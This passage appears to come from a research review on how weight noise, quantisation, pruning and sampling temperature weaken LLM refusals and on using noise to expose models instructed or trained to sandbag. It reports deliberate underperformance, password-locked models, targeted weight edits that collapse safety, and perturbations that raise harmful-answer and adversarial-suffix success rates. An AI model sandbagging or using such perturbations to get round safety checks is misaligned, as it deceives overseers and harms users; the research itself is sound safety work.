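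Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used weight noise as a baseline for their own method. They tuned every method on separate questions and report the average of five trials, which avoids the inflation from picking the best noisy copy. These are their MMLU scores for models with an instruction to underperform:

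| Model | Without noise | With weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% |
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% |

Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with weight noise. Showing them five solved examples raised their scores to 51% and 58%, so the models had the ability but the noise did not expose it. Two models locked by a different training method, circuit breaking, had close to zero accuracy under noise.

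Adding noise to a model's weights often stops it from following an instruction to underperform, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that noise disrupts trained suppression of an ability before it disrupts the ability itself.

### Harmful answers under weight noise and rounding

*Aligned but Fragile* tests refusal more directly. It measures perplexity, average accuracy on 11 ability tests and harmful answers in the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under several kinds of disturbance. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 rated the answers.

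| Disturbance | Perplexity | Ability | Harmful (HarmBench) | Harmful (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weak weight noise | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Medium weight noise | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
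| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

Under weight noise, refusal and ability weakened together, with no sign that refusal collapsed first. Rounding the weights to 4 bits came closer to the pattern expected from the popular argument. It raised perplexity less than mild weight noise did but doubled the rate of harmful answers. The same rounding had no such effect on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the HarmBench rate went from 29.7% to 27.7%.

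Automated judges of harmfulness differ most when the text is worst. With 4-bit weights and activations, Qwen2-7B had a perplexity above 3,000, so its answers were too degraded to count as compliance. The HarmBench classifier found none of them harmful, Llama Guard marked 72% as harmful, and a search for refusal phrases counted every answer as a successful attack.

A hundred steps of further safety training lowered Llama's HarmBench rate to 6.7% without noise and 12.0% with strong weight noise. The noise still added 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 before this training, so the training mostly lowered the noise-free rate. Ten more steps with an optimiser that tests randomly perturbed weights left the rate under noise at 12.0%. When those steps changed only the most sensitive layers, the rate fell to 10.7%.

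A targeted change to the weights can do far more damage than a random one. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an earlier study in which modifying a specific 3% of the weights caused safety to collapse, while modifying a random 3% had a negligible effect.

### How rounding error differs from noise

If a model stores weights on a grid with spacing $q$, rounding moves each weight by at most $q/2$, with a typical error of $q/\sqrt{12}$. If these errors were independent and equally large everywhere, rounding would act like weight noise with $\tau = 0.29q$.

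Rounding error depends on the weight's value. Any weight smaller than half a rounding step becomes zero. The step size often depends on the largest weight in a group, so one large weight increases the errors of its neighbours. Some methods also use sample texts to decide which weights to protect. If harmful requests are rare in the sample, the error could be larger on them than on ordinary text. This might explain why 4-bit weights reduced Llama's refusals more than expected from its perplexity, but nobody seems to have tested it.

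The damage from rounding activations depends even more on the coordinate axes. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 100, the others are around 1, and a 4-bit format covers the whole vector with levels from −7 to 7. The spacing between levels is about 14, so every ordinary coordinate rounds to zero. Isotropic noise of the same length as this rounding error would leave strong readings intact. Formats that give smaller groups of coordinates their own spacing avoid much of this damage.

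### What compression does to the refusal direction

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared quantisation with pruning, which sets weights to zero. They recomputed the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that a single direction still controlled refusal in each one. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99 in quantised models and ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned models.

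Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantised models are safer because their refusal direction stays in place. The attack results don't support this well. In one pruned version of Llama-2-7B, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the original, yet plain harmful requests succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 16% before pruning. In another, the similarity was 0.34 and the success rate was 60%, but Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, including broken text. They give no attack results for the quantised models.

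The low cosines also partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions. They selected the best layer and token position separately for each model, and the position changed for most pruned models. Directions from two positions can differ even in an unchanged model.

A cosine near 1 between the refusal directions before and after a perturbation can miss a shift in the activations. Any shift common to harmful and harmless requests cancels out when the direction is computed. Weight noise produces such a shift when the requests' activations have high cosine similarity to each other, and rounding may as well. The direction would then barely change, but a fixed cut-off would misclassify many requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection onto the refusal direction, though this didn't always change behaviour.

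Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning also made precomputed adversarial suffixes more effective. Their success rate rose from 9% to between 13% and 35% on Llama-2-7B, depending on the pruning method, and from 1% to 4% or 13% on Llama-3-8B. The removed weights evidently mattered more to refusal than to the suffixes' effect, whereas embedding noise disrupts the suffixes more than refusal. However, pruning isn't random, and the phrase search may have inflated these rates too.

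### Randomness in sampling

Sampling adds no noise to any vector. If token $k$ has a score of $z_k$ after the last layer, the model picks it with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. As $T$ approaches 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. For a given text, the activations are the same at every temperature. Two runs diverge only once they pick different tokens, because the model then reads different text. Random edits to a prompt, by contrast, change what the model reads from the start, and can weaken refusal as well as disable suffixes.

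Suppose a reply can begin only as a refusal or an answer, and at $T = 1$ the model starts a refusal 99% of the time. Raising the temperature to $T = 2$ lowers the odds of a refusal from 99:1 to about 10:1 and raises the chance of starting an answer from 1% to 9%, regardless of the geometry of the activations.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts. Changing only the seed altered the label for 5–12% of prompts at $T = 0$ and 13–24% at $T = 1$. However, full compliance was lowest at $T = 1$, perhaps because some replies no longer engaged with the request.

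Changes at $T = 0$ are surprising because greedy decoding ignores the seed. Larsen attributes them to tiny differences in GPU rounding and to inconsistent labels from the judge. Some requests may therefore lie so close to a boundary that numerical error can change the reply. An experiment that adds noise also needs repeated runs without it. Otherwise, researchers may blame the noise for changes that would have happened anyway.

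Refusals lost at high temperature can also be recovered. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at $T = 2$, with a filter that removes very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. On prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, 91.9% of sampled replies were still coherent refusals. The paper's method first generates a few tokens greedily. If these match the opening of a known refusal, the model completes the refusal greedily. Otherwise, it discards them and samples from the prompt as usual. The method raised the share of coherent refusals to 98.3%.

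In a faster variant, Howard and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. When the classifier was confident, the model could skip the greedy test. This variant chose between greedy decoding and sampling about as accurately as the original method. The refusal signal can therefore be read before the model samples its first token, and high temperature loses refusals during sampling.
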